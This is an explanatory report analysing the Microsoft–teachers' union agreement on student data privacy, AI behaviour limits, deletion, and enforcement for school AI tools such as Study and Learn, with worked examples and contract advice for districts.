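- It must keep records of what it did, why, for how long and with what safeguards, and make them reasonably available for audit.
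- It may not use the data to train, test or improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is testing or improving a specific safety or security tool.
- The burden of proof is on Microsoft to show that it met these conditions, and anyone applying the exception must read it narrowly.

The exception for improving safety tools means the boy's remark could still help train an AI model. A safety classifier is a model that sorts messages into categories, such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern". The Standard defines training as any use of data to alter a model's behaviour, which includes improving a classifier. The AFT's release describes the training ban without mentioning the exception, as do Gioino and Keierleber. Microsoft's fact sheet says near the top that student data "will not be used to train AI models" and mentions the exception only in its list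 of principles.

There is a good case for the permission because teenagers do not always write about self-harm in obvious terms. A classifier that wasn't trained on their writing may miss a child in danger or flag a quotation from a novel. But under this exception, Microsoft has most reason to study the messages that pupils would least want a stranger to read.

The wording is less clear when the safety tool and the chatbot are the same model. Microsoft may build safety functions into a broader system, and engineers can train a chatbot to respond more carefully when a pupil mentions self-harm. That would improve a safeguard but also change a generative model. Read literally, the exception might allow it. But Microsoft's officer must be able to confirm that no improvements passed from the safety systems into any other model, and it is unclear how this applies when there is only one model. Since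 the exception must be read narrowly, the safer reading is that Microsoft may train a separate classifier on pupils' messages but not the chatbot.

The conditions also rule out "behavioral inference". This cannot cover every inference from behaviour, because detecting grooming requires drawing conclusions from how people write to each other. Presumably Microsoft may infer from messages that a pupil is at risk, but may not use the same messages to work out which pupils lose interest fastest.

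### If the remark signals self-harm

A student's complaint about lost sleep might not raise a safety concern. If the student goes on to write about self-harm, the exception lets Microsoft process the message to detect and investigate the danger and reduce the risk. It does not require Microsoft to tell a teacher or parent. Principle 4 requires the company to evaluate its safeguards for such content, including its crisis protocols, but the Standard does not specify who should receive an alert.

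Principle 3 also lets Microsoft share covered data with a third party, presumably including the emergency services, to ensure the safety of minors. The conditions of the safety exception should still apply, so Microsoft would have to keep what it shared to a minimum, but it would not need the district's approval first. Before turning the product on, a district should find out who would receive an alert about a pupil and whether that person would see it late at night.

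### What Microsoft may collect

Under Principle 2, Microsoft may collect, process or store only the data it strictly needs to deliver the product that the district bought. This can include a pupil's school, course, teacher, device or rough location, but only if the product needs them. For example, Study and Learn may need a record of which assignment a pupil opened, but it probably doesn't need the street the pupil was on.

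Without the district's explicit written approval, Microsoft may not:

- track anyone's precise location or monitor location continuously, unless there is a documented safety or operational need;
- track behaviour, log keystrokes or continuously monitor attention in the background;
- build long-term profiles of students or educators;
- collect biometric data, including facial recognition, voice prints, gaze tracking and inferred emotions;
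- collect more than it needs for the immediate session, administrative controls or oversight.

The district can therefore lift any of these bans by giving written approval. Principle 2 does not require parents' approval, apart from the consent that COPPA may require for a child under 13. Microsoft must give districts a way to record which of those children have consent. The exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress covers the whole list.

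The Standard does not define "behavioral tracking", so it may be unclear which classroom features count. Sparks notes that Microsoft promises teachers who use its Learning Zone app "real-time visibility into student activity". A teacher who watches answers come in during a lesson is supervising the class, and the list allows for "oversight". A minute-by-minute record of each pupil, kept all year, would look much more like tracking. A district that plans to use such features could ask Microsoft to state in writing what it counts as tracking.

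Microsoft must also complete a privacy impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's data, before it activates a new feature that is likely to reduce students' privacy or safety. It conducts the assessment under its own standard practices. Districts can ask for the relevant documents, but Microsoft may attach confidentiality terms, so a district might not be free to show parents anything worrying it finds.

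### Can Microsoft track students?

The AFT announced that students can "never be tracked" under the agreement. Gioino likewise reported that companies "cannot track students". Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data* mentioned the safety exception to the training ban but described the ban on tracking as absolute.

The agreement allows more tracking than the AFT announced. Microsoft may track students' location or behaviour with a district's written approval. It may also track location without that approval if "a documented safety or operational need" appears in the principles or in Addendum A. None of the ten principles describes a need for precise location, and Addendum A applies only to the Academy's own use of Microsoft's products, so a district would probably have to approve the tracking or write the need into its own contract. That is a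 safeguard, but "operational need" is vague. A district that wants what the AFT announced should ask Microsoft to leave that phrase out.

Microsoft's fact sheet is closer to the text, but it understates the restrictions. It describes tracking, profiling and biometrics as practices that "require limits and review", when Microsoft generally may not engage in them without the district's prior, explicit written approval.

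### Who owns the data, and who else may see it

Under Principle 3, the boy's remark and the agent's reply belong "exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students", which here means the district and the boy, not Microsoft. The principle does not divide ownership between those two, but the district gets the tools for exporting and deleting data, so if they disagreed about keeping the conversation, the boy would have to persuade the district.

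Teachers are in a weaker position than students here. Sparks begins her article with a teacher who uploads detailed lesson plans to her school's AI curriculum tool and cannot tell whether they will be used to train the next model. If the tool is a covered product and her district has adopted the Standard, they won't be. But although a teachers' union negotiated the agreement, the ownership clause names only the district and its students, so the Standard does not give her ownership of the lesson plans. Whether she can take them to another school depends on copyright law and her employment contract.

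Microsoft may not sell, license, share or transfer covered data except to provide the services the district requested, comply with the law or ensure the safety of minors. It will use the first exception most, because other companies do some of its processing. Microsoft must publish a list of those companies, give districts a way to learn of additions in advance, and consider districts' objections. A district that still does not accept a new company can cancel the affected product without penalty.

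Microsoft may not use covered data for advertising, product development or research, but it may use a pupil's message to improve a safety classifier. The AFT's promise that data will not be "sold or repurposed" is therefore mostly right, though this exception does allow a new use. ABC News describes the exception as one for data that could help protect students. It also protects Microsoft's products, because the company may use covered data to investigate malicious activity. If the boy tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its filters, Microsoft could study how he did it.

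Microsoft must keep covered data in the European Union or North America. A district can find out which region holds its data, but the Standard does not give it a right to choose. "North America" includes Canada and Mexico, so a district that wants its data to stay in the United States needs an extra term in its contract. The Standard only requires Microsoft to "maintain" data in those regions. The Academy's stricter checklist for its own use of AI products calls for both storage and processing there, and a district could copy that wording.

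### What the product remembers

Some AI products save facts about a user for use in later conversations. If Study and Learn stored the fact that the boy's father was out of work, that note would be a "memory file" under the Standard. Microsoft may use the file only to serve the boy. He must be able to see it in plain language, erase it permanently and switch memory off without losing access to the product. For younger pupils, a parent or guardian can do this through the district.

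Principle 3 gives individual users the right to delete memory files, but the district decides how long to keep prompts and replies. Deleting the agent's memory of the boy's father could therefore leave the transcript in the district's Microsoft 365 account. Sparks writes that "students and customers" would control export, retention and deletion, but most of that control belongs to the customer.

The district can also turn memory off for everyone. Under Principle 2, it "must" do so for any memory feature not covered by its own retention and deletion rules or equally protective ones. But Principle 5 states that nothing in the Standard imposes an obligation on a district or requires it to change its settings. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and it is doubtful that anyone could enforce the duty, so administrators would do well to check the setting themselves.

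### How the remark is deleted

The district decides how long prompts and replies are kept, and Microsoft deletes them on that schedule. The Academy says it wants its own users' session data deleted when each session ends, unless it chooses a longer period for an educational reason. The Standard sets no such default for districts. Principle 10 refers to "a maximum retention period as described in Principle 3", but Principle 3 only limits how long Microsoft may take to delete data after the district starts the deletion. If the district never sets a period or asks for deletion, the only limit is the general rule that Microsoft may not keep data longer than the service needs.

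Once the district starts a deletion, Microsoft has up to 180 days to permanently remove the data from its active systems. It must also delete backup copies, or make them "commercially unrecoverable", on a schedule of no more than 180 days. The Standard does not specify whether the two periods run at the same time or one after the other.

If the district deletes the boy's conversation on 1 March 2027, the remark must be gone from active systems by 28 August. The backups must also be gone by then if the two periods run at the same time, but if the second starts only when the first ends, a copy could survive until 24 February 2028, almost a year after the deletion began. The longer reading is plausible because the limit for backups applies to "purge cycles", and a backup made on 27 August could still contain the remark and would have only just begun its own cycle. Since Principle 3 calls for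 a "contractually agreed timeline", a district can settle the matter by asking for one final date that covers every copy.

Microsoft can keep some data longer if it needs it for legal reasons, as evidence or under the safety exception. If the boy's remark led to a self-harm investigation, Microsoft could keep it until the investigation no longer required it and then de-identify it instead of deleting it, so the remark might outlast the rest of his conversation. Microsoft must also log access to covered data and keep the logs for at least 180 days, so there may be a record that somebody opened the conversation after the conversation has been deleted.

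The district also has to consider where else the remark might be. Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in Copilot Notebook Study Guide* says that a study guide made from a pupil's documents goes into the pupil's own OneNote notebook. If the boy had put the remark in his notes and made a guide from them, deleting his chat history might not remove it from the guide. An institution's export or deletion request covers the guide along with other documents. Microsoft may keep basic telemetry about the tool, such as how often people use a feature, but not the content of notes or answers.

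When the deletion is complete, the district can ask Microsoft to confirm it in writing. It would be sensible to ask whether the confirmation covers backups and whether Microsoft has kept any data for safety or legal reasons.

### Leaving Microsoft

A district can export its covered data at any time for free. Principle 3 calls for standard, machine-readable formats and gives JSON, CSV and PDF as examples. Other software can usually import JSON and CSV easily. PDF works for reading an old conversation but is poorly suited to moving thousands of them to another supplier, so a district would benefit from settling the format before it needs the data.

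If the Standard ends for any reason, Microsoft must wait at least 30 days before deleting the data, to give the district time to export what it can. Under Principle 9, Microsoft may not create technical or contractual barriers that make switching suppliers materially harder or more expensive. Thirty days is still short for a large district, particularly if they fall in the summer holidays.

After the contract ends, Microsoft must keep deleting data at the district's direction for two years or until it no longer holds any, whichever is later. The bans on training and sale are permanent, but the advertising ban is not listed among the duties that expressly outlast the contract. Principle 3 says no covered data may "ever" be used for advertising, which should be enough, but a district that wants to be sure can add the ban to the list.

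## What limits apply to how the AI behaves with students?

Three principles in the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft deal with how AI behaves with students. They address behaviour that rules about data would not prevent, such as a chatbot befriending a lonely teenager, handing in her homework or deciding which maths class she belongs in. Principle 4 covers safety and human oversight, Principle 8 covers accessibility and fairness, and Principle 9 covers new features. Like the rest of the Standard, these principles apply only to covered products such as Study and Learn.

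### Companion chatbots

Principle 4 forbids "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" designed to do any of the following:

- foster emotional attachment or dependency;
- keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires;
- simulate friendship;
- encourage people to disclose sensitive information.

The ban has no age limit and protects teachers as well as pupils, whereas the AFT's proposal in May covered only students under 16. But if a pupil grew fond of a patient tutor that was available late at night, Microsoft would have broken the rule only if it had designed the tutor to produce that effect. A district would have to infer the purpose from the product's behavior, such as a chatbot telling pupils it has missed them.

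Microsoft advertises Study and Learn as an "AI-powered learning companion". The label alone doesn't breach the ban, because the agent's stated job is tutoring, but the word is awkward for a company that has promised not to supply companions. Streaks and badges that reward pupils for coming back every day are harder to judge. They may keep pupils engaged longer than the work requires, but they are probably not "companion-style", so the ban might not apply.

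The ban on encouraging disclosure also has to allow for crises. If a boy tells Study and Learn that he wants to hurt himself, it might sensibly ask whether he is safe, which invites him to disclose something very sensitive. Microsoft could reasonably defend that question as a safeguard, but not routine questions about pupils' home lives.

### Dangerous subjects and wrong answers

Microsoft must test its safeguards ("evaluate risk mitigations") for self-harm, suicide, sexual content, abuse, violence and other high-risk subjects likely to come up at school. The Standard does not set a minimum level of performance for the safeguards, set how often Microsoft must test them, or require it to publish the results.

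K-12 Dive reported that Microsoft's tools must "be designed to avoid harmful or manipulative experiences", and Microsoft's fact sheet uses almost the same words. The signed text has no such general rule. It has the companion ban, the duty to evaluate safeguards, and a rule against deliberately building or maintaining a system that generates content Microsoft knows to be materially false or misleading.

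An ordinary mistake does not break the rule on false content if Microsoft has reasonable safeguards and acts when it learns of a significant problem. Study and Learn giving one pupil the wrong formula for kinetic energy would be an ordinary mistake. A district would have a much better complaint if teachers reported that the tool kept doing this and Microsoft did nothing, so copies of such reports are worth keeping.

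Covered products must also tell users that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong. One indicator at the start of a session is enough if the user stays in a clearly identified AI tool. The warning about errors must suit the pupil's age, but the Standard does not specify how often it should appear.

### Controls by age and grade

Districts can turn covered products on or off by grade, age and use, with tighter settings for children under 13. Microsoft's account labels are the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, so a district that wants a tutor in tenth grade but not in eighth has to create separate groups of users and set the controls for each. The tighter settings don't affect Study and Learn, which children under 13 cannot use, but they would apply if Microsoft released a covered product for that age group.

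### If the AI can hand in homework

The Standard's term "agentic or action-taking feature" covers sending messages, submitting work, changing settings, using another company's system and buying things on a pupil's behalf. If an AI assistant only drafts a message to a pupil's lab partner, it has produced information and hasn't used such a feature.

Districts must be able to disable all such features for students. Those that have consequences outside Microsoft's own systems must be off by default, and only an authorised district administrator may turn them on. The administrator's approval must be explicit, and three further conditions apply:

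- The feature's permissions must be limited. An assistant allowed to submit assignments should not also be able to read the pupil's email.
- A human must provide "appropriate" oversight, which the Standard does not define.
- A complete log must record what the AI does.

Parents have no say in this decision under the Standard, although a district could give them one.

Read literally, the off-by-default rule covers only actions outside Microsoft's own systems. It therefore applies when an assistant submits a pupil's report through Canvas, another company's learning platform, but not when it submits the same report through Microsoft Teams. A later sentence allows "any such capability" only with the district's explicit approval. If "such" means every action-taking feature, Microsoft needs that approval for Teams as well. If it means only features that act outside Microsoft's systems, the company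 could turn on homework submission in Teams by default, as long as administrators could switch it off. A district can remove the ambiguity by adding that the rule applies inside Microsoft's systems too.

Safety tools may be on by default if they do not take consequential action outside Microsoft's systems on their own. For example, a tool could flag a threat of violence, but it could contact the police only if a person had reviewed the case or the district had approved controls for doing so.

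These limits probably do not apply to the Microsoft product where they are most needed. THE Journal's *Redesigned Microsoft Copilot Will Build Apps and Work on Its Own* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after the user logs off. The agent is part of the general version of Copilot, which the Standard excludes. THE Journal notes that locking Copilot Chat to Study and Learn keeps pupils away from its general-purpose features, but a district has to choose that setting.

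### Human review

Under Principle 4, AI may not make decisions for teachers and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". The words "allowing for" probably mean that review must be possible, not that it must happen. For example, a covered product could propose grades for 120 essays and show them to the teacher beside an "Accept all" button. Microsoft would probably have kept its promise even if she pressed the button after four seconds without reviewing anything, because she could have read every essay first.

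A district could object that a design that encourages people to skip the review doesn't allow for a "meaningful" one. This is a fair argument, particularly if the product hides the essays or gives no reasons for the grades, but the Standard doesn't define "meaningful".

"Prior approval" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a teacher approves each decision before it takes effect, or that an administrator approves an automated process once for the whole school year. The first reading fits better with the principle's statement that AI tools "do not replace human judgment".

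Microsoft's fact sheet summarises the rule as "High-risk decisions require human review." The signed Standard covers all decisions, but it requires only an opportunity for review, or approval in advance, rather than the review itself.

### The uses that teachers are told to avoid

Further down, Principle 4 lists five prohibited uses of AI, with "no exceptions":

- grading work with AI when no person checks the grades;
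- letting AI decide on discipline, or recommend it after analysing how a student or teacher behaves;
- letting AI choose students' courses, sort them into ability groups or refer them to special education;
- using AI to judge the emotions or mental state of students or teachers;
- monitoring students or teachers in order to predict what they will do.

The sentence that introduces the list says that "the Academy will instruct" educators not to use AI in these ways. Microsoft has not promised to enforce this rule, although a parent who saw only the list could assume that its products will refuse such uses. The list does not bind teachers either, because the Standard places no obligations on districts. The Academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive, but even if it succeeds, most American teachers will not have heard the rule from the Academy.

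Some of Microsoft's other duties overlap with the list. Principle 2 restricts tracking, profiling and biometric data, which makes some kinds of surveillance harder. Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in the Study and Learn Agent* says the agent does not assess or grade students. But none of this clearly stops a teacher from pasting a student's essay into a lesson-planning tool and asking whether the student sounds depressed.

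A district that wants to block these uses has to do much of the work itself. It can first set rules for its own staff, as New York City did when it barred teachers from using AI to grade or to decide who graduates. It can then use the Standard's controls to turn off products for particular uses. Principle 4 does not clearly entitle a district to switch off one function, such as suggested grades, and keep the rest of the product. If Microsoft offers no separate switch, the district may have to keep the whole tool or turn it all off.

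A district could also address the problem in its contract. The Academy's form for its own use of AI products prohibits automated grading without review, disciplinary decisions, companion-style interactions with students, and autonomous action without approval. A district could copy these prohibitions and add placement, emotional assessment and surveillance, which the form omits. A list of prohibited uses might bind only the district's own staff, so the contract should also require Microsoft to disable the functions, though Microsoft would not have to agree to these terms.

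A clause about covered products, however well written, would not apply to general-purpose Copilot, where a teacher can paste in thirty essays and ask for a grade for each. To address that use, the district would need its own staff rules, some monitoring, or a separate agreement with Microsoft.

### New features

Principle 9 opens with the claim that "Educators, not vendors, decide" how covered products change in classrooms, but the rule that follows is more modest. Microsoft may not activate a feature "without notice and ability to manage settings" if the feature brings new data practices, new autonomous actions or material changes in how the AI works. Administrators can then turn the feature on or off.

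This lets Microsoft switch many features on first and leave the district to opt out, as it has done before. On 17 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that its lesson-making app, Learning Zone, would be on by default for all education customers from 1 January 2026, and that administrators could opt out at any time. That gave them 45 days' notice, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. The notice came before the Standard, but the same approach would probably satisfy Principle 9, except for student features that must start switched off.

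The notice period is uncertain. The Academy's checklist refers to "required 30-day notices", but Principle 9 gives no number of days and leaves notices to the district's existing agreements with Microsoft. Microsoft may deliver them by email, through an administrator portal or on a website. A district that wants 30 days should put that in its contract, and name a person to receive the notice.

If Microsoft replaced the model behind Study and Learn and the tutor began giving away more answers, the district could disable the agent, but Principle 9 would not entitle it to keep using the previous version.

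### Accessibility and fairness

Principle 8 requires covered products to work with screen readers and keyboards, and to include text-to-speech, dictation, captions for audio and video, and translation for pupils learning English. Every feature in a subscription must be available to all the district's students and educators, so a family cannot buy its child a better tutor within the school's subscription, though it can still pay for one at home.

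Microsoft must test its tools across diverse groups of students. If a tool performs materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners, Microsoft may deploy it only if it discloses the known limitations and presents a plan to fix them. Because this covers only known limitations, a company that tests less will have fewer to disclose.

Microsoft acknowledges in its *Flashcards Transparency Document* that it has not specifically evaluated the flashcard tool for the many dialects of English, so schools can't tell from the document whether the tool works worse for pupils who write in the dialect they speak at home. Microsoft also says Study and Learn supports 40 languages besides American English, but that doesn't show whether it teaches equally well in all of them.

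The privacy rules make fairness harder to test. Microsoft may not use covered data to benchmark its models, and Principle 8 does not authorise it to collect or infer sensitive facts about students. It therefore cannot simply sort pupils' conversations by race or disability and compare the results. It can use properly authorised research studies, public datasets or synthetic data, which are slower or less like a real classroom. That seems a reasonable trade-off for not using pupils' everyday conversations as test data, but Microsoft will have to seek out evidence of unfairness that it won't get from everyday use.

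There is also a drafting error in Principle 4, which says Microsoft "must conduct regular fairness testing results". It is unclear whether the company must share the results or only run the tests. Sharing them with the Academy is the more natural reading, because the sentence appears under "Required transparency practices" and the Academy plans to review the results each year. Districts should ask for their own copy.

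### The independent study

Within 12 months, by September 2027, Microsoft must fund a peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The Academy or an independent academic institution will choose the researchers, who will control the questions, methods, findings and publication. Microsoft may advise them but may not edit, delay or suppress the work.

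These are strong protections for company-funded research. The choice of researchers is still a weakness, because Microsoft also helps fund the Academy. A university with no such connection would be a more convincing judge.

Microsoft "will fund" the study within 12 months, but the text does not require anyone to publish it by then. Peer review alone can take many months, so schools may wait until 2028 for the findings. The Standard lapses in September 2028 unless the parties renew it. The study must cover "AI products used in schools", which does not necessarily require a separate result for each Microsoft product.

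Microsoft's fact sheet lists the study among ten "contractually enforceable protections for schools", but no school can enforce it. The Standard makes it a commitment solely between Microsoft and the Academy, and says that no customer or other third party may rely on it. If Microsoft failed to pay, only the Academy and the AFT could pursue the matter, through the same procedure that applies to the December guide.

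### What outsiders can check

A district can test some of these duties with a dummy student account, while for others it has to rely on Microsoft:

| Duty | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| AI labels and error warnings | Whether they appear |
| Action-taking features off by default | The administrator settings |
| Accessibility | Whether the product works with a screen reader, keyboard and captions |
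| Human review | Whether the product offers it, but not whether teachers do it |
| No companion features | How the chatbot talks, but not what Microsoft designed it to do |
| Self-harm and violence safeguards | Replies to sample messages, but not Microsoft's full evaluation |
| Equal performance for different groups | Little, without a properly designed study |

Microsoft says its privacy, security and responsible AI teams reviewed Study and Learn before release. Such a review can catch serious problems, but the reviewers work for the company that wanted to release the product.

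*Microsoft Learning Zone Official Findings Report Jan 2026* (2026) is an outside review of Microsoft's lesson-making app by ISTE, an education technology organisation. It assesses the app on learning science, user experience, accessibility and content quality. These criteria are useful, but a school would need different evidence to find out whether the app's AI serves English learners as well as other pupils.

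Microsoft must also publish plain-language documents on how its covered products generate answers, what data the models were trained on, and the known ways the products fail. The Academy can request further documentation, including aggregated performance data, and Microsoft must provide it within 30 days. Districts have no equivalent right under Principle 8, so a district that wants the performance data will have to ask the Academy or negotiate its own access.

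## How does a district make the promises binding, and what if Microsoft breaks them?

Under Principle 5 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft, a district enforces the protections through its own contract with the company. That contract determines most of what the district can do about a violation, including how much money it can recover.

### Does a district have to ask?

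It does, although Brad Smith suggested otherwise when he said in Gioino's article that every district would be protected from 1 November. Sparks likewise wrote that the standards "will apply to existing contracts" from that date.

The signed text and Microsoft's fact sheet contradict this, and so do most other accounts. The AFT announced that districts "can incorporate" the protections, K-12 Dive reported that they "can add" them, and Engadget reported that the protections would "become available". Gioino's own article describes the Standard as legally enforceable "once written into" a district's agreement.

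Microsoft could have made Smith's version true by adding the principles to its Product Terms, the general conditions for customers' subscriptions. The Standard does not appear in the entries for 1 and 15 November in *Summary of Changes* (2026), Microsoft's public log of changes to those terms. A month later, Spelhaug spoke of districts that had expressed interest in the terms, which suggests that districts did not already have them.

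In the AFT's release, Smith promised to "extend this agreement to every school district", which probably meant offering it to them. The commitments that the Academy enforces cover only customers who opted in, so a district that assumed it was covered automatically and did nothing could not rely on the Academy to step in.

### From request to contract term

A district that wants the protections would go through roughly these steps:

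1. Find its existing contracts with Microsoft.
2. Ask Microsoft to add the Standard's protections to one of them.
3. Compare the wording that Microsoft offers with the Standard.
4. Specify which document wins if two of them conflict.
5. Get both sides to accept the change, and keep the signed copy.

A district may find more than one contract in the first step. In September 2024, for example, Northshore School District and Microsoft completed a Washington State form, the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024). A district can have an agreement like this alongside its software licence, and the Standard allows the new terms to go into either.

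Districts can make the request at any time, and Microsoft must make the process "easy to find and easy to use". The Standard gave Microsoft 90 days to open the offer but sets no deadline for handling each request, on which the company only has to "work diligently". A district would have no contract claim of its own over a delay, so it would have to complain to the Academy.

Step 3 matters because Microsoft may use different wording, as long as it meets or exceeds the Standard's "substantive protections". Microsoft does not appear to have published a model amendment, so a district may not see the wording until Microsoft sends it. It is unclear whether "substantive protections" include the technical rules in Addendum B, such as encryption standards and deadlines for fixing security flaws, so a district that wants those rules should ask to attach the addendum.

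The Standard's terms could conflict with Microsoft's other contract documents. Microsoft's *Campus and School Agreement* (2018), a standard contract for American educational institutions, lets the company store and process personal information in any country where it or its service providers have facilities. The Standard confines covered data to the European Union and North America. Microsoft's licensing terms also give its Data Protection Addendum priority over everything else in a customer's agreement. If a district puts the Standard's terms in a separate document, the older addendum could therefore override them. The Standard recommends stating which document controls, which can be done in one sentence.

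For the last step, papers from the University of North Texas System show how Microsoft's education contracts fit together. They include Microsoft's *Alternative Acceptance Form* (2020) and a signature form that lists the main agreement, the order document and a coded amendment. Both sides agree to everything on the list, so leaving an amendment off it could cause trouble later. Microsoft accepted this contract on 18 December 2020, with an effective date of 1 November. A district adopting the Standard could also ask for an earlier effective date, which would help if a violation was discovered between the request and the signature.

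Schools may also buy through resellers, which Microsoft calls licensing solution partners. Microsoft's *agreement preparation and submission* explains how to prepare the documents and optional attachments for its school programmes. A district that uses a reseller should make sure Microsoft itself accepts the amendment, because a reseller's promise would not normally bind Microsoft.

### Interest is not adoption

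The roughly two dozen districts that Spelhaug mentioned to Keierleber had expressed interest but had not necessarily signed an amendment. Interest might mean an email to a sales representative or a contract awaiting the superintendent's signature.

The United States has about 13,000 school districts, so even if all two dozen had signed, fewer than one in 500 would have the protections. The offer had been open for only a month, and school boards and their lawyers are slow, so this number is a poor guide to how many will eventually sign. But it does show how many districts can go without the protections when they have to sign up for them instead of getting them automatically. The Standard asks Microsoft to encourage adoption as a "best practice", but does not require anyone to publish a list of the districts that have adopted it, so parents have to ask whether theirs has.

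### What a district can do about a violation

If a district's contract includes the terms, the district can end the contract over an uncured material breach, meaning a serious violation that Microsoft has failed to fix. It can also seek damages and any other remedies the contract or the law allows.

Under the 2018 Campus and School Agreement, the district could end its "Enrollment", the document through which it orders Microsoft's products. It would first have to give Microsoft 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the problem couldn't be fixed in that time. Ending the Enrollment could mean losing email, Word and Teams along with the AI tutor, and few districts would do that during the school year because Microsoft had sent a notice late. Either side can also end the agreement without cause on 60 days' notice, but this isn't a quick way out because existing enrolments run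 to the end of their term.

Turning off the product is a more practical response, because a district can do that in its own settings without proving a violation. According to Microsoft's fact sheet, providers must fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended". In the signed text, the express power to pause deployment belongs to the Academy.

Damages are likely to be modest. The Standard sets no amount and leaves the district with the remedies in its existing agreement, so any cap on liability in that agreement still applies. The words "without limitation" in Principle 5 mean that the list of remedies that follows is incomplete, and do not remove the cap.

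Microsoft usually caps its liability for any incident at a low amount, what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months. Law Insider, an online collection of contract clauses, lists 64 contracts with this limit, including Microsoft Customer Agreements, and also shows it in Microsoft Enterprise Agreements. Two contracts in the collection set the cap at 24 times the monthly fee instead.

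Suppose a district pays $180,000 a year for Microsoft 365. Microsoft breaks the security terms, data leaks, and the district spends $1 million on investigators, lawyers and letters to families. Under the usual cap, the district could recover at most $180,000. The cap in those two contracts would allow $360,000, which suggests Microsoft will sometimes agree to more. A district that wants a higher cap for student data has to negotiate one, because adopting the Standard does not raise it.

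The amount a district could recover is less clear when the product is free. Microsoft's *Online Services Supplemental Terms and Conditions*, an older set of terms, limited liability to direct damages of up to 12 months' fees and treated free services separately. Study and Learn comes at no extra cost, so Microsoft might argue that the district paid nothing for it, and the district would reply that it paid for the subscription that includes it. The amendment could settle this by basing the cap on the price of the whole subscription.

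Money is the wrong remedy for some violations. If Microsoft trained a model on a class's essays, the district would struggle to show what that had cost it, so it would do better to ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. The Standard's notice and repair procedures do not prevent a district from urgently seeking an injunction against prohibited training, unlawful disclosure of data or a serious threat to students' safety.

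A family might also sue the district over a leak. In the Standard, Microsoft promises to defend the Academy and the AFT against claims by districts and users that arise directly from a covered product, and to pay any final award of damages. It makes no such promise to districts, so the AFT negotiated better protection for itself on this point than for the schools that adopt its terms. The 2018 agreement requires Microsoft to defend schools only against intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that its software infringes a patent.

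### What the Academy and the union can do

The Academy can enforce the Standard directly, and the AFT shares some of the Academy's powers even though it is not listed as a party. They must go through several stages before they can punish Microsoft.

Microsoft first discusses with the Academy and the AFT how to fix the problem. It then has a "reasonable" period to do so, which depends on the problem's complexity and the risk to students and has no maximum. As long as Microsoft has started a repair and is pursuing it diligently, the Academy and the AFT may not revoke its participation merely because the repair is unfinished. If the two sides disagree about whether Microsoft broke the Standard or whether the repair is good enough, their senior representatives must consult. The Academy or the AFT can revoke Microsoft's participation only after these steps, and only for a material or repeated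 violation.

Microsoft would then have to stop describing itself as a participant. The Academy and the AFT could announce the revocation and give a general reason, if the statement was accurate, disclosed nothing confidential and did not treat a disputed matter as settled. Microsoft would get five business days to comment on a draft, or less time if a delay would prolong serious harm, but it could not veto the announcement. It would also have to publish the statement on its trust page, a public web page on security and compliance that the Standard requires.

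This is probably a stronger deterrent than damages. Microsoft signed the Standard when parents and school systems were turning against classroom AI, and a public expulsion by the teachers' union would do it more harm than refunding one district's annual fee. But the union would be reluctant to carry out the threat, because it would lose its first signatory and the Academy would be denouncing one of its funders. Revocation would probably also end the commitments that Microsoft owes only to the Academy, such as the yearly statement on training, but it would not release Microsoft from the terms in districts' contracts.

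The Academy can also go to court under the law of the state where it is located, New York. Like a district, it can seek an urgent injunction without first finishing the discussions.

### What a parent can enforce

The Standard gives parents no express right to sue. They are not parties to it or to the district's contract, and the section on remedies mentions only the Academy, the AFT and Microsoft's education customers.

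A parent's lawyer could still argue that outsiders have the right to enforce parts of the agreement. Microsoft and the Academy expressly barred outsiders from enforcing two commitments, the one that produced the December guide and the one to fund an independent study, which may imply that outsiders can enforce the others. The agreement's title page also describes its purpose as protecting "Students, Families and Educators". But the argument is weak because courts generally want clear evidence that the parties meant to let an outsider sue, and benefiting from a contract is not enough. The Standard also refers customers to their own agreements for enforcement.

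Parents can put pressure on the people who do have rights by asking the school board whether it has adopted the terms and asking to see the contract. Some districts' privacy agreements with Microsoft, including Northshore's, are online. Principle 8 requires Microsoft to provide a way for families, students and teachers to report bias, accessibility failures or harm. Reporting a problem gives a parent no right to a remedy, but a dated report could help a district show later that Microsoft knew about it. Parents keep any rights they have under existing law.

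### A data breach, from notice to remedy

Suppose a district has adopted the Standard. At 4 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, Microsoft's engineers see that someone has been downloading its pupils' conversations with Study and Learn, but they are not yet certain that the person is an intruder.

Microsoft must notify the district "without unreasonable delay", and no later than 72 hours after it becomes aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach. The deadline is therefore 4 p.m. on Monday 8 March, because the weekend counts toward the 72 hours. The first notice may be incomplete if it identifies what Microsoft is still investigating, and the company must send updates as it learns more. It must also cooperate with any regulator.

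If a subprocessor spotted the problem first, the 72 hours might have started earlier. The Standard defines the "AI Provider" to include its contractors and subprocessors, so a district could argue that their knowledge counts as Microsoft's. Microsoft might well disagree. An amendment could settle this by starting the 72 hours when either Microsoft or a subprocessor finds out.

The notice goes to the district, and the Standard does not require Microsoft to contact families. The district should give Microsoft a contact who checks messages on weekends. The Academy's checklist for its own use of AI products calls for breach contacts and a plan for the first 72 hours, and a district could prepare the same.

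The Standard sets no fixed deadline for closing a security hole after a breach. Gioino reported that Microsoft must fix security issues "within a set deadline", which is true of flaws found in its yearly penetration test. Under Addendum B, Microsoft has 30 days to fix critical and high-severity findings and 90 days to fix medium ones. After a breach, the Academy must give Microsoft a reasonable time to fix the problem, while the district relies on the repair period in its own contract.

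A data theft does not by itself prove that Microsoft broke the contract. If the intruder used an unknown flaw, and Microsoft had followed the security rules and sent its notice on time, the district's claim would be weak. If the intruder logged in as a Microsoft employee whose account lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), Microsoft would have broken Principle 6. The district could then seek damages up to the cap. It might also be able to terminate the contract without waiting 30 days, since no repair can make the stolen conversations private again.

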